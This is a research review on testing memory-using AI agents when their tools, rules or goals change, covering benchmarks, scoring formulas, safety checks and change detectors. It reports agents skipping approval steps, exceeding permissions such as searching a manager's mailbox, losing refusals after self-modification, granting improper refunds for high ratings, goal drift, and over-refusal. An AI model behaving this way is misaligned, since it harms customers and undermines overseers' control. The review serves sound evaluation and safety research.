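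An agent that repeatedly rewrites its memory or skills can damage them even when the environment stays the same. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a saved rule for reading numbers from documents that was first revised to favour keeping units, then to favour dropping units already stated in the question, and later revised again for currency. In other cases, edits overwrote useful skills. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compared ways of keeping notes over a stream of problems. Accuracy was 43.2% when the agent rewrote its notes in place, 50.0% when it could only add to them, and 76.6% when it kept the raw records. Tests of these agents therefore need a no-change control, just as tests of retrained models do.

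An agent may fail to act on a note even when the note is correct. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the retrieved notes included the latest correct value in 55 hard test episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for this failure with 400 scenarios in which new evidence makes a remembered fact about a user obsolete. It checks whether the agent recognises that the old fact is outdated, rejects a question that assumes the old fact, and applies the new one without a reminder. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) adds a step that revises the agent's draft answer to fit the change. This raised the score on a strict version of the test from 0.686 to 0.736, but did not improve results on a harder set of cases.

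*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring four things after a change: how long the agent takes to detect the change, how many steps it takes to recover, how long errors from outdated information continue, and how much damage there is to abilities that should not have changed. It also recommends a matched run with the agent's stored experience cleared, because the same task may be hard even for an agent with no memory, as *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out.

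Combining the cleared run with a no-change control gives four conditions. Here are some invented success rates for the refund agent:

| | Tool stays the same | Tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept | 95% | 50% |
| Memory cleared | 70% | 60% |

The change lowers the agent's score by 45 points with its memory and by 10 points without it, so the old notes account for 35 points of the drop. After the change, the agent scores 10 points lower with the notes than without them.

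### How ReScopeBench scores tasks and stored knowledge

ReScopeBench, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tracks both the tasks and the notes. It simulates 18 applications, including cinema booking, course registration and robot deliveries. Agents work through 352 tasks in streams of 16, 24 or 32, with one to three silent changes in each stream. Of the 26 changes, eleven affect rules, four structure, four resources, three permissions and two tools, and the other two are mixtures.

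Each of 20 models went through every stream twice. In one run it kept its memory, skills and searchable records of past tasks, and in the other the software cleared them after every task. Limits on tool use stopped agents from rediscovering everything for each task.

Let s⁺(t) be the score on task t with retained experience and s⁻(t) the score without it, both out of 100. For a stream of T tasks, the two overall averages are

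experience-enabled performance = (1/T) Σ s⁺(t),

baseline performance = (1/T) Σ s⁻(t).

If D is the set of tasks that are the first to feel a change, then

drift-onset performance = (1/|D|) Σ s⁺(d), summed over the tasks d in D.

This score includes any adapting that the agent manages during the task itself.

To score the notes, Huang and colleagues listed the facts that an agent should know at each point and had GPT-6 Astra judge which ones the agent had stored correctly. They grouped related facts. For a group that a change affects, N is the set of facts the agent now needs to record, and V is the set of facts that are still valid and that it had right before. Let z(c, k) be 1 if fact c is correct after the k-th task since the change, and 0 otherwise. Then

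update coverage = (100/|N|) Σ z(c, 1), summed over the facts c in N.

Recovery timeliness uses τ, the first k at which every fact in both N and V is correct:

recovery timeliness = 100(L − τ + 1)/L,

where L is the number of tasks from the change until the next change or the end of the stream. If the agent never gets all the facts right together, the score is 0.

Suppose a change alters two facts in a group and eight tasks remain. An agent that records one of the two after the first task, and has every fact in the group correct after the third, scores 50 for update coverage and 75 for recovery timeliness. An agent that records neither after the first task but both after the second scores 0 for update coverage and 87.5 for recovery timeliness.

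Recovery timeliness also depends on when the change comes. L ranges from 4 to 12 in ReScopeBench, so an agent that has everything right after three tasks scores 50 in the supply-chain application and 83 in the backup application. The score is fair for comparing models, which all face the same schedule, but unsuitable for comparing one change with another.

### What happened after the changes

The table shows five of the 20 models:

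| Model | All tasks, experience cleared | All tasks, experience kept | First affected tasks | Update coverage | Recovery timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-4-Argon | 25.86 | 81.12 | 50.37 | 37.63 | 78.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.86 | 77.50 | 42.11 | 29.37 | 74.12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.94 | 74.98 | 46.75 | 33.27 | 72.89 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 25.70 | 72.47 | 40.51 | 33.53 | 65.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.07 | 62.48 | 38.21 | 29.05 | 59.17 |

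Gemini-4-Argon, the best model overall, averaged 81.12 over the whole stream but 50.37 on the first affected tasks. Every stream included a change, so it is unclear how much of the 31-point difference the changes caused. Some of the first affected tasks may be harder, and many come early, before the agent has learned much.

Still, 50.37 is about twice what the model averaged without experience. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, agents with outdated experience did worse than agents with none. The results probably differ because each change in ReScopeBench makes only part of an agent's knowledge obsolete, and because some outdated calls fail visibly. In one case, GPT-5.5 tried to deliver a file to a directory that had moved, received an error and saved a warning. Two tasks later it looked up the new directory, corrected that detail in its note and kept the other five, then used the note for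 five more deliveries.

Gemini-4-Argon had the highest update coverage of any model, at 37.63%. Low coverage can reflect changes that an agent hasn't yet seen and so can't record. For the file-delivery application, Huang and colleagues traced 122 cases in which a model had to replace a fact it knew. After the first affected task, the models had recorded 13 replacements, had seen but not recorded 8, and had not yet looked up the other 101. Three tasks later, their notes had 92 right but lacked another 26 that the models had seen, including 14 they had recorded correctly and then lost.

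GPT-6 Astra came second in recovery timeliness but tenth in update coverage. Second and tenth place in update coverage are only about four points apart, and each model ran each stream once, so the exact ranks mean little. But a high score for eventual recovery doesn't guarantee a quick first response.

Agents recovered more fully from structural changes, such as a moved directory, than from changes to the tools that complete a job. Huang and colleagues measured the advantage of experience as the score with it minus the score without it. This advantage fell by 35.98 points at structural changes and by 36.63 at tool changes. By the fourth affected task, it was 0.16 points below its earlier level after structural changes and 8.69 below after tool changes. Replacing an address may be easier than learning a new procedure. In course registration, for example, the agent had to enrol some students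 by a new route, queuing them and then promoting them. However, the study compared four structural changes with two tool changes in different applications, so differences between the applications could explain the gap in recovery.

The agent had more trouble correcting old facts than keeping valid ones. In 487 cases, it had known every fact that was about to change and at least one that would stay valid. In these cases, the share of changed facts it had right rose from 21.47% after the first affected task to 64.63% after the fourth, while the share of unchanged facts it still had right stayed between 88% and 91%.

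Recovery timeliness measures only the first success, not whether it lasts. In 10.26% of the 1,520 cases where an agent got a whole group of facts right with at least two tasks left, it lost at least one of those facts within the next two tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, for example, recorded some new directory identifiers after the second affected task but had dropped them by the fourth. A tester can catch such relapses by requiring the notes to stay correct for several tasks in a row. The tester should also search every store, because Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote new identifiers into its memory while the old ones remained in a skill.

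GPT-6 Astra judged the notes, including its own, without seeing which model had written them. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with about 99% of Astra's decisions. This shows that the scoring is consistent, but two models from one company could make the same mistakes.

### When correct notes are not enough

In two applications, Huang and colleagues could trace which facts each request needed. Within the same tasks, agents completed 95.31% of requests when their notes held all those facts and 71.28% when any were missing. Most of the gap came from requests that the agents never submitted.

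That comparison doesn't prove that better notes caused the better results, since the requests could differ in other ways. Over the whole benchmark, the rank correlation between the completeness of a model's notes and its next task score was about 0.44. After Huang and colleagues controlled for differences between models, tasks and positions in the stream, the correlation fell to 0.15 for structural knowledge and 0.10 for rules.

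An agent can also check too much. One task asked for four corrections to clinical-trial forms with a budget of 17 units, and each correction used two units and each lookup five. All four models that Huang and colleagues examined had the necessary facts in their notes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 relied on those notes and made all four corrections with eight units. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro made one lookup and still finished. GPT-5.4 used 15 units on three lookups and had enough left for only one correction. If the forms had just changed, relying on the notes might have been the worse choice. A fair test therefore needs tasks from both before and after a change, so that it penalises agents that never check and agents that always do.

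### Successive versions instead of a live change

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead scores agents on successive versions of the same environment. The benchmark has three parts. The first turns 89 command-line tasks into chains of four or five versions. In one chain, the goal is always to publish a web page on port 8080, but the deployment method, folder, permissions and branch rules change between versions. The second part follows real updates to 12 software projects, and the third asks multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences shift.

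Within a command-line episode, nothing changes. The agent gets instructions written for that version and a fixed workspace, and a program tests the result. Step accuracy is the share of versions that the agent solves. Chain accuracy is the share of chains in which it solves every version. (For preferences, a version is a question.)

On the command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 had a step accuracy of 62.8% and a chain accuracy of 31.8%. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 53.8% and 39.3%, so it solved fewer versions but more complete chains. Xu, Li and colleagues interpret low chain accuracy as a sign that agents are unreliable when environments evolve, but it would be low even if the versions were unrelated. An agent that solved each of five unrelated tasks with a probability of 62.8% would solve all five only 9.8% of the time. GPT-5.5's chain accuracy was much higher than that, probably because some tasks are easy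 in every version and others are hard in every version.

For software, chain accuracy is instead the number of updates the agent completes before its first failure, divided by the length of the chain. Recovery after that failure doesn't count. In a chain of ten, an agent that fails only the first update scores 0, while one that completes the first five and fails the rest scores 50%.

Step accuracy can show whether an agent copes with each new version, and chain accuracy can show whether it does so consistently. Neither measures how far performance drops after a change or how long it takes to recover, because each version has only one scored episode and nothing changes while the agent is working. The basic command-line agent carries no memory from one version to the next, so its results can't show how outdated notes affect an agent. In the software part, the benchmark installs the reference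 solution after each step, whatever the agent did. This keeps the steps comparable but prevents the agent's early mistakes from affecting its later work.

EvoArena does measure one kind of loss well, because its software tests include checks that passed before an update and should still pass afterwards. The share of updates that broke such a check fell from 9.09% to 6.32%, averaged over three models, when agents used a memory system that logs what each revision replaced and why. The log can also confuse an agent. GPT-5.5's accuracy on questions about how a preference had developed over time fell from 50.9% to 46.6% when the model had access to the log.

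A tester could turn the command-line chains into a transition test by giving an agent several tasks in each version, letting it keep its notes, and plotting its score against the number of tasks since the version changed.

### The same change for users with different histories

A change can disrupt one user's agent but not another's, because the two agents have stored different things. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by applying the same change to agents with different stored histories.

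One example is an assistant that writes statistical reports. A light user's agent has no saved skills that depend on tools. A power user's agent has a note on how to call the statistics tool, a saved skill that makes the call that way, and old report templates that include raw identifiers. Then the tool starts to require an extra setting, and a new privacy policy bans raw identifiers. The light user's agent may fail once, read the error and recover. The power user's agent may repair its direct calls but keep failing whenever it uses the old skill. It may also publish raw identifiers from an old template.

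Qian and colleagues propose five measures, calculated separately for each user:

- Adaptation latency (α_L) is the number of the first relevant request that starts a run of m successes.
- Graceful degradation (γ) is the share of cases calling for a fallback in which the agent admits the problem, makes no unsupported claim and offers a concrete next step.
- Safety and privacy preservation (σ) is the pass rate on policy checks after the change divided by the rate before it.
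- Cross-dimensional coherence (κ) is a similar ratio for checks that do not depend on what changed.
- The regression rate (ρ) is the share of tasks the agent had solved for this user that it now fails.

If m = 3 and an agent's results after the change are fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, its latency is 4. Unlike recovery timeliness, this measure is not affected by a single lucky success. The policy checks matter because accumulated memory can also weaken an agent's safety limits.

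The regression rate needs a control run in which nothing changes, because an agent that passes any given task 90% of the time will fail about a tenth of its previously solved tasks on a second attempt anyway. The rate will also be unstable for a light user with few solved tasks to repeat.

Qian and colleagues checked 15 existing benchmarks and found that none did all four of the following: introduce a change at a definite moment, carry stored information across it, measure the change's effects on other parts of the agent, and vary what each user had stored. ReScopeBench, which appeared four months later, carries stored information across a change, but it compares an agent's own notes with an empty store rather than comparing two users' histories.

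So far this is a proposal without a full experiment. Its main results come from a simulation in which the researchers set how likely the agent was to repair each fault. A simulated agent that made repairs after errors took three requests to adapt for each user, but it lost none of the light user's earlier tasks and half of the power user's. The measures can therefore distinguish two cases with the same recovery time, but nobody has yet shown how often real agents behave this way.

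### Testing ways to keep memory current

An operator who adds a safeguard against outdated notes has to test the safeguard too, because some obvious ones do little. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 46% of runs with outdated experience succeeded when the documentation was complete. Announcing that the service had changed raised this only to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised success to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives at the start. When the documentation didn't explain the change, 25% of runs succeeded with the instruction next to the request, about the same as without it.

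Telling the agent to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch worked in both cases, with success rates of 91% and 69%. The agent needed 6.5 and 10.6 model calls per task, respectively, compared with about 3 for an agent with valid experience.

Another approach is to check stored skills before the agent uses them. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts each skill's assumptions about outside services and software, then checks only those. The system caught 76% of known problems and raised no false alarms in 599 cases where the skill was still sound. It would help the refund agent only if the new unit appeared somewhere it could check.

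Checking every note all the time takes a lot of work, so an operator might give each note an expiry date. *ERRAND* (2026) compared fixed expiry periods with a method that adjusts its checks to the changes it finds. When simulated tools changed slowly, fixed periods scored 68.3% and the adjusting method 69.7%. When the tools changed ten times as often, the scores were 46.7% and 67.5%. A simple policy of eager rechecking scored 62.5% at the faster rate, although it had done slightly worse than fixed periods at the slower one. An operator should therefore test a safeguard at several rates of change, including one faster than any seen so far.

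## Checking safety limits throughout the transition

An agent can regain its success rate after a change by dropping a safety restriction. Suppose refunds above 500 euros need a manager's approval, and the payments tool then switches from euros to cents. A refund of 40 euros now appears as 4,000. An agent that compares this number with the limit of 500 sends nearly every refund to a manager, and its success rate falls. If it then learns to skip the approval step, the success rate recovers, but a refund of 900 euros also goes out without approval. A curve of completed refunds would show the recovery but not the missing approvals.

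In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) measured this kind of divergence while training a small language model to complete computing jobs. The model's instructions limited how many outside requests it could make, but its tools let it exceed the limit and get more done. Training that rewarded only completed work raised the amount of verified work from 0.675 to 0.908. With the limit in place, the share of runs with violations rose from 27.1% to 75.0%, and the share that finished the job without a violation fell from 72.9% to 25.0%.

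Shen also trained a model with a penalty for violations. On 32 unfamiliar tasks whose requirements changed along the way, both models did all the work, so they would have had identical task scores. The model with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of runs, and the other in 53.1%.

A safety check from before the change is also weak evidence of safety in a system that has since altered itself. *SafeAdapt* (2026) gives an example from small grid worlds. An agent with a perfect safety record on one task learned a second task without any safeguard. It earned the highest possible reward on the second task, but none of its runs on the first task were safe any more. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, uses "state-transition safety" for the requirement that safety properties still hold after each update.

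### Repeating a fixed set of checks

To track safety through a transition, a tester can prepare a set of requests before the change, each with a rule the system must not break. At each step after the change, the tester copies the system, runs the requests on the copies, counts the violations and discards the copies. The requests stay the same so that the counts are comparable, but the tester has to judge the responses by the rules in force at that step. If the shop lowers its approval limit to 300 euros, an unapproved refund of 400 euros becomes a violation.

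Running safety checks on copies of the system prevents the checks from changing the system itself. An agent with memory might otherwise save its test answers and reuse them with customers. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on long coding sessions, asking each test question in a copy that is later discarded, while the original session continues. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) also switches off an agent's ability to modify itself during safety tests, and never shows it the safety results.

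The tester should report violations as absolute counts. If an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day goes from passing 99.9% of checks to passing 99.5%, its violations rise from 10 a day to 50. The ratio of the two pass rates, which Qian and colleagues propose as a measure, would be 0.996, which looks almost perfect. A count of zero doesn't rule out violations either. An agent that passes 100 independent checks could still break the rule in up to 3% of similar requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a shop with 200 refunds a day, that would be up to six violations daily.

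As with forgetting, an average can hide a short burst of violations, so the tester should also compare the worst step of the transition with the worst step of a control run in which the environment doesn't change.

### How agents lose safety by modifying themselves

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word misevolution for cases where an agent's changes to itself cause harm that nobody intended. They tested four routes:

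- **Model.** Language models updated their weights by training on tasks they had generated themselves. All of them gave fewer safe responses afterwards. A computer-use agent that chose its own training tasks had refused harmful instructions before, and carried them out after.
- **Memory.** A coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. It had refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests before and refused 54.4% after, while the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.
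- **Tools.** Agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it in a second, where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of these cases were unsafe.
- **Workflow.** An optimisation program spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding agent to raise its coding scores. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning arrangement combined three separate answers, and tended to pick the more detailed one even when it was more harmful.

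Most of these experiments took measurements only at the start and end of the transition, and the tool experiment had none from before the agents made their tools. Shao and colleagues measured safety during the transition in two cases. They tested two models every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training, and safety declined gradually. They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past cases, and gave it 10 test queries every 10 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed.

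The logs suggest that the collapse began with an unreasonable refund, which the agent granted between rounds 50 and 60 and which received a high rating. Afterwards the agent treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning. However, this was a single scenario with 10 queries per check, so it shows that a sudden collapse can happen but not how often.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated their checks more systematically in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Agents built on seven models did harmless household tasks and saved what they learned, and every 20 steps the researchers gave them a set of harmful instructions. The share of these instructions that the agents carried out rose early and then levelled off. It did not return to its starting level for any model, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800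 steps.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether longer prompts alone made agents more likely to carry out harmful tasks. On a set of harmful web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% without stored experience and 51% with it. When they replaced the experience with extra instructions of the same length, the figure was 38%, so the content of the experience mattered much more than its length. The stored notes described how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm but also led the agents to refuse some harmless requests.

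In a related test with a fixed store of experience, GPT-4o went from carrying out 37% of harmful tasks to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17% to 23%. Both are relative increases of about 35%, but GPT-4o's rate rose by 13 percentage points and Claude's by only 6.

The agents in these studies became less safe even though no one changed their environment, so the agent in the no-change control has to keep learning too.

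Das and colleagues compared self-modifying agents with agents that could not modify themselves, to measure how much self-modification contributes to safety failures. Over 3,435 attempts each, the self-modifying agents had 1,105 safety failures and the others had 833, so most of the failures would probably have happened without self-modification. The difference is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because the study adjusted tasks to find ones where only the self-modifying agent failed. The self-modifying agents usually completed more tasks, so a score based only on task completion would have favoured them.

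*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an environment change, because its agents practised on easy mathematics problems and then faced hard ones. The researchers had trained one small model to use a coding tool when it helped. It used the tool on 57.3% of hard problems with no easy problems beforehand, 41.4% after one and 17.2% after five, while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. These figures decline gradually, with the largest fall after the first easy problem, although Han and colleagues describe a tipping point. Giving up a useful tool is not a safety violation, but an agent might give up a verification step in the same way.

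### Switching an agent from one goal to another

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The agent's main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The researchers instructed it to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain value, and then to return to the main goal. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 trading quarters, and the researchers scored the agent on the ten quarters that followed.

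Two scores compare the agent with a baseline agent that had the main goal from the start. Let φ be the share of the available budget that goes into low-emission stocks, and ψ the share of the final portfolio still in the high-emission stocks bought for profit. With e for the tested agent and b for the baseline,

drift through action = φ_b − φ_e,

drift through inaction = ψ_e − ψ_b,

and a negative result counts as zero. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent 60%, drift through action is 0.2. If they end with 5% and 45% of their portfolios in high-emission stocks, drift through inaction is 0.4.

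Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Drift generally increased with the length of the first phase, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action (buying the wrong stocks) in 240 runs. But its drift through inaction (keeping the wrong stocks) was 0.72 after the longest first phase, when messages also pressed it to keep pursuing profit. A safety check that covers only new actions would miss this kind of failure, such as an agent that stops granting itself access to customer files but keeps the access it already has.

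Two further tests help explain the drift. In one, Arike and colleagues cleared the agent's context at the switch but left its portfolio unchanged, and drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase. In the other, they replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length, and drift was mostly much lower. The agents' record of their earlier actions therefore seems to matter more than the length of the session.

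These scores cannot show recovery. Drift through action adds up all ten quarters, so an agent that errs for three quarters and then corrects itself still has a positive score. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reran the simulation with newer models and a score for each quarter:

GD_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A_t − M_t)/T_t,

where A_t is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M_t the money in stocks that don't, and T_t the total budget. The score is 0 when all the money fits the goal and 1 when none does. Uninvested money counts half, so an agent with 70% in the right stocks, 20% in the wrong ones and 10% in cash scores 0.25.

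Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at almost zero drift for 30 quarters. But when the newer models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. Replacing a drifting model in the middle of a session may therefore not stop the drift.

In another test, after the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without adding a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually succeeded. This test is close to a silent change of rules, but it included only ten runs per model, newer models have since replaced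 those tested, and choosing the wrong stocks is not the same as breaking a safety limit.

### Long sessions without a change

An agent can exceed its permissions even if neither its environment nor its memory changes. Cao and colleagues gave 13 models 648 tasks with no attacker involved, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that went beyond the agent's authority. In one example, an agent drafting an email searched a manager's mailbox for extra details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% of tasks but overstepped in 57.1% of runs, and it completed the task without overstepping in only 39.9% of runs. For most tasks, at least one model found a permitted way to succeed.

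These tasks include temptations by design, so the violation rates do not represent ordinary use. However, they show that a high rate after a change may be normal for the agent. Cao and colleagues also found that most overstepping was collecting too much data early in the task. If an operator changes a tool and then starts a new session, violations typical of any new session could be mistaken for an effect of the tool change.

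Low violation rates can mislead as well. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9% of runs but completed only 26.9% of tasks. An agent that stops working after a change also stops breaking rules, so the safety curve alone would make this look like an improvement.

Persona drift is a change in how a model presents itself. A model that says it has no preferences in a new conversation may name a favourite programming language after a long coding session. Ding and colleagues collected 57 real coding sessions and measured persona drift at several points in each. A judge model scored answers from 0 (fully drifted) to 3 (fully in the style of an assistant). The drift gap is the average score after meaningless text of the same length minus the average score after the real session.

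Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.3 points. In many cases the gap was present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily over the session's 9,643 steps. Summarising the conversation to save space did not reliably remove it. These results are evidence against the idea that an agent gets a little worse with every step.

Ding and colleagues found that unrelated coding sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real one, while meaningless text did not. A tester who used meaningless text as the control for a changed session would therefore blame the change for an effect that any real work produces. The study measured style and formatting, however, so it does not show that long sessions cause safety violations.

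*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent was more likely to break the rules on a case after correctly deciding a similar one earlier in the session. If the tester ran all the safety checks in one copy of the system, their order could therefore affect the results, so each check should have its own copy.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more dramatic figures for long sessions. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, with agents modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and two Claude models, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. Part of the comparison is also circular, because Rath classifies systems as stable or drifting using an index that includes how often people have to intervene, then reports that people intervene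 more often in the drifting ones. The figures may help an operator decide what to measure, but they are not a reliable basis for predicting when an agent will fail.

### An assistant tied to its user's old values

Sometimes the users change, and an assistant that has learned their earlier preferences may slow that change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this mathematically. V is a user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of those values, and E is the values that best suit current conditions. At each step, the assistant updates its estimate by λ(V − M). The user moves towards current conditions by w(E − V) and towards the assistant's estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of the assistant's influence. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of other people.

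Suppose conditions shift by a constant amount v at each step. If we leave out exploration and other people, all three quantities eventually move at the same speed. The assistant is then v/λ behind the user, and the user is

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

behind current conditions. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.2, the user is three times as far behind as without the assistant. A faster-learning assistant, with λ = 0.4, would increase the distance by only half.

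This result is theoretical, and Tomašev and colleagues support it with simulations, not data from real users. In their model, they also assume that there is a best set of values for the conditions and that people move towards it. But the result suggests a failure that ordinary tests would miss. The assistant could match its user's preferences closely at every step, and so score well, while prolonging the user's own transition.

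### Where direct evidence is missing

The closest measurements of safety after an environment change come from reinforcement learning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) compares methods mainly by number of violations and reports reward separately. Fixed safety constraints reduced violations but remained vulnerable when conditions changed strongly.

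*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* defines three measures for its simulated driving test. The early rate is the share of unsafe steps in the first 1,000 steps after a change, averaged over all changes. The late rate is the same average for steps 3,000 to 5,000, and the peak is the highest share in any 1,000 consecutive steps. Evaluators can use the three together to distinguish a short burst of violations from a lasting increase, if the changes are far enough apart.

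In the main experiment, traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so about 500 more changes followed within each early window. Unsurprisingly, the unprotected driver's early and late rates were almost the same, at 6.90% and 6.98%. Even in the slowest setting tested, conditions changed about every 100 steps. The published figures are also inconsistent: for two of the three protected versions, the peak is lower than the early rate, which is impossible under the definitions because every early window is a run of 1,000 consecutive steps. The experiment supports the claim that the protection reduced violations under constant change, but it doesn't show how safety recovers after a single change.

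Three experiments with language-model agents each covered part of the problem, but none measured how often an agent breaks a safety limit at each step after its environment changes, compared with a matched agent whose environment stays the same. Zhao and colleagues repeated safety checks but did not change the environment. Menon and colleagues switched the goal but measured investments. Huang and colleagues changed tools and rules without telling the agents, which had memory, but scored only their task performance and notes.

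Such an experiment could reuse much existing material. A tester could take one of ReScopeBench's streams of 24 tasks, prepare a second version without the changes, and run 100 safety checks on copies of the agent after every task in both versions. That would take 4,800 safety runs for each model, before any repeats. Checking after every task near a change and less often elsewhere would require fewer runs.

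## Monitoring a real change when correct answers arrive late

In the tests described so far, the tester makes the change and can run a second copy of the system without it. In live use, a supplier, another team or the customers make the change, so the operator doesn't know when it began and has no control run. The operator may also have to wait weeks or months for the correct answers. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. A company may confirm a fraud only after a chargeback, and a lender discovers a default months after granting the loan. A system that adapts within a week can finish adapting before the first correct answer arrives.

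### Scoring each prediction when its answer arrives

The most common way to score a model that keeps learning is prequential evaluation, also called test-then-train. The model makes a prediction, the operator scores it when the correct answer arrives, and the model learns from that answer only after the scoring. Every request therefore tests the model on an example it has not yet learned from. Haug and colleagues recommend this over periodic tests on held-out data, which they would use only when both the data and the model are known to be stable.

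The operator then averages the results over a sliding window or with fading weights. With fading weights, the average error E changes after each result by

Eₜ = αEₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)eₜ,

where eₜ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose α is 0.99 and the error rate jumps from 5% to 70%. The faded average is expected to reach 31% after 50 results and 46% after 100, while a sliding window of 100 results reaches 37.5% and then 70%. The faded average is slower here but also steadier. By a formula in Prati and de Faria (2026), *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, it is about as noisy as a plain average of 199 results.

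When answers arrive late, the operator should score the prediction the user received. *When Does Oversampling Help?*, a 2026 paper on delayed labels, does this by storing each prediction until its answer arrives. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) also describes continuous re-evaluation, in which the model revises its prediction while it waits. Revised predictions show how quickly the model is learning, but they don't help a user who has already acted on the first one. The operator should also plot each result by the date of the prediction, because if delays vary, plotting by arrival date will spread a sharp drop over several weeks.

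The answers that arrive may also be unrepresentative. A customer who receives 40 cents instead of 40 euros will complain, but one who receives too much may not. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. According to Prati and de Faria, scores based on the available answers are late but unbiased if neither the delay nor which answers arrive depends on the system's decision or the correct answer. Otherwise the scores can be biased, and the operator needs a random audit.

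Rare cases need especially long windows. Suppose 1% of the shop's 200 daily refunds exceed 500 euros, and the operator wants a 95% chance of having at least one audited case in the window. If audit results arrive immediately, a window of 299 refunds is enough. If they take 30 days, the window has to include another 6,000 refunds whose results are still missing. A window is even more likely to miss rare cases when they arrive in bursts. In one simulation by Prati and de Faria, 57.6% of windows contained no example of a class, although a formula that assumes independent arrivals predicted under 1%.

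Without a control run, a change in the mix of requests can look like a failure. If an agent gets 95% of ordinary requests right and 60% of difficult ones, its accuracy falls from 91.5% to 84.5% when the share of difficult requests rises from 10% to 30%, even though it handles each kind as well as before. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor accuracy separately for each true class. When only the mix of classes changed, their detector raised no excess false alarms, while detectors that track the overall error rate did.

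### Detecting a change with ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a widely used change detector that Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It keeps a window of recent results and repeats these steps:

1. Add the newest result to the window.
2. Try every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compare their error rates.
3. If the two rates differ by at least a threshold ε for some cut, discard the older part and test the remaining window again.
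4. If no cut meets the threshold, keep the whole window and wait for the next result.

Discarding the older part counts as an alarm, and the position of the cut gives a rough date for the change. In the version that Komiyama and colleagues analyse, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₁)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n₂)),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results in the two parts. A smaller δ makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The table assumes 5,000 results from before the change and observed error rates equal to the true ones.

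| Rise in error rate | New results needed, δ = 0.01 | New results needed, δ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 65 points | 6 | 39 |
| 20 points | 73 | 636 |
| 10 points | 374 | About 6,100 |

The tiny value of δ is reasonable because ADWIN tests every cut after every result. Komiyama and colleagues prove that with δ = 1/T³, the probability of no false alarm over T results from a stable stream is at least 1 − 2/T. For 10,000 results, δ is 10⁻¹² and the probability is at least 99.98%. Their proof also avoids a mistake in the original analysis, which treated the window length as fixed although it depends on the data.

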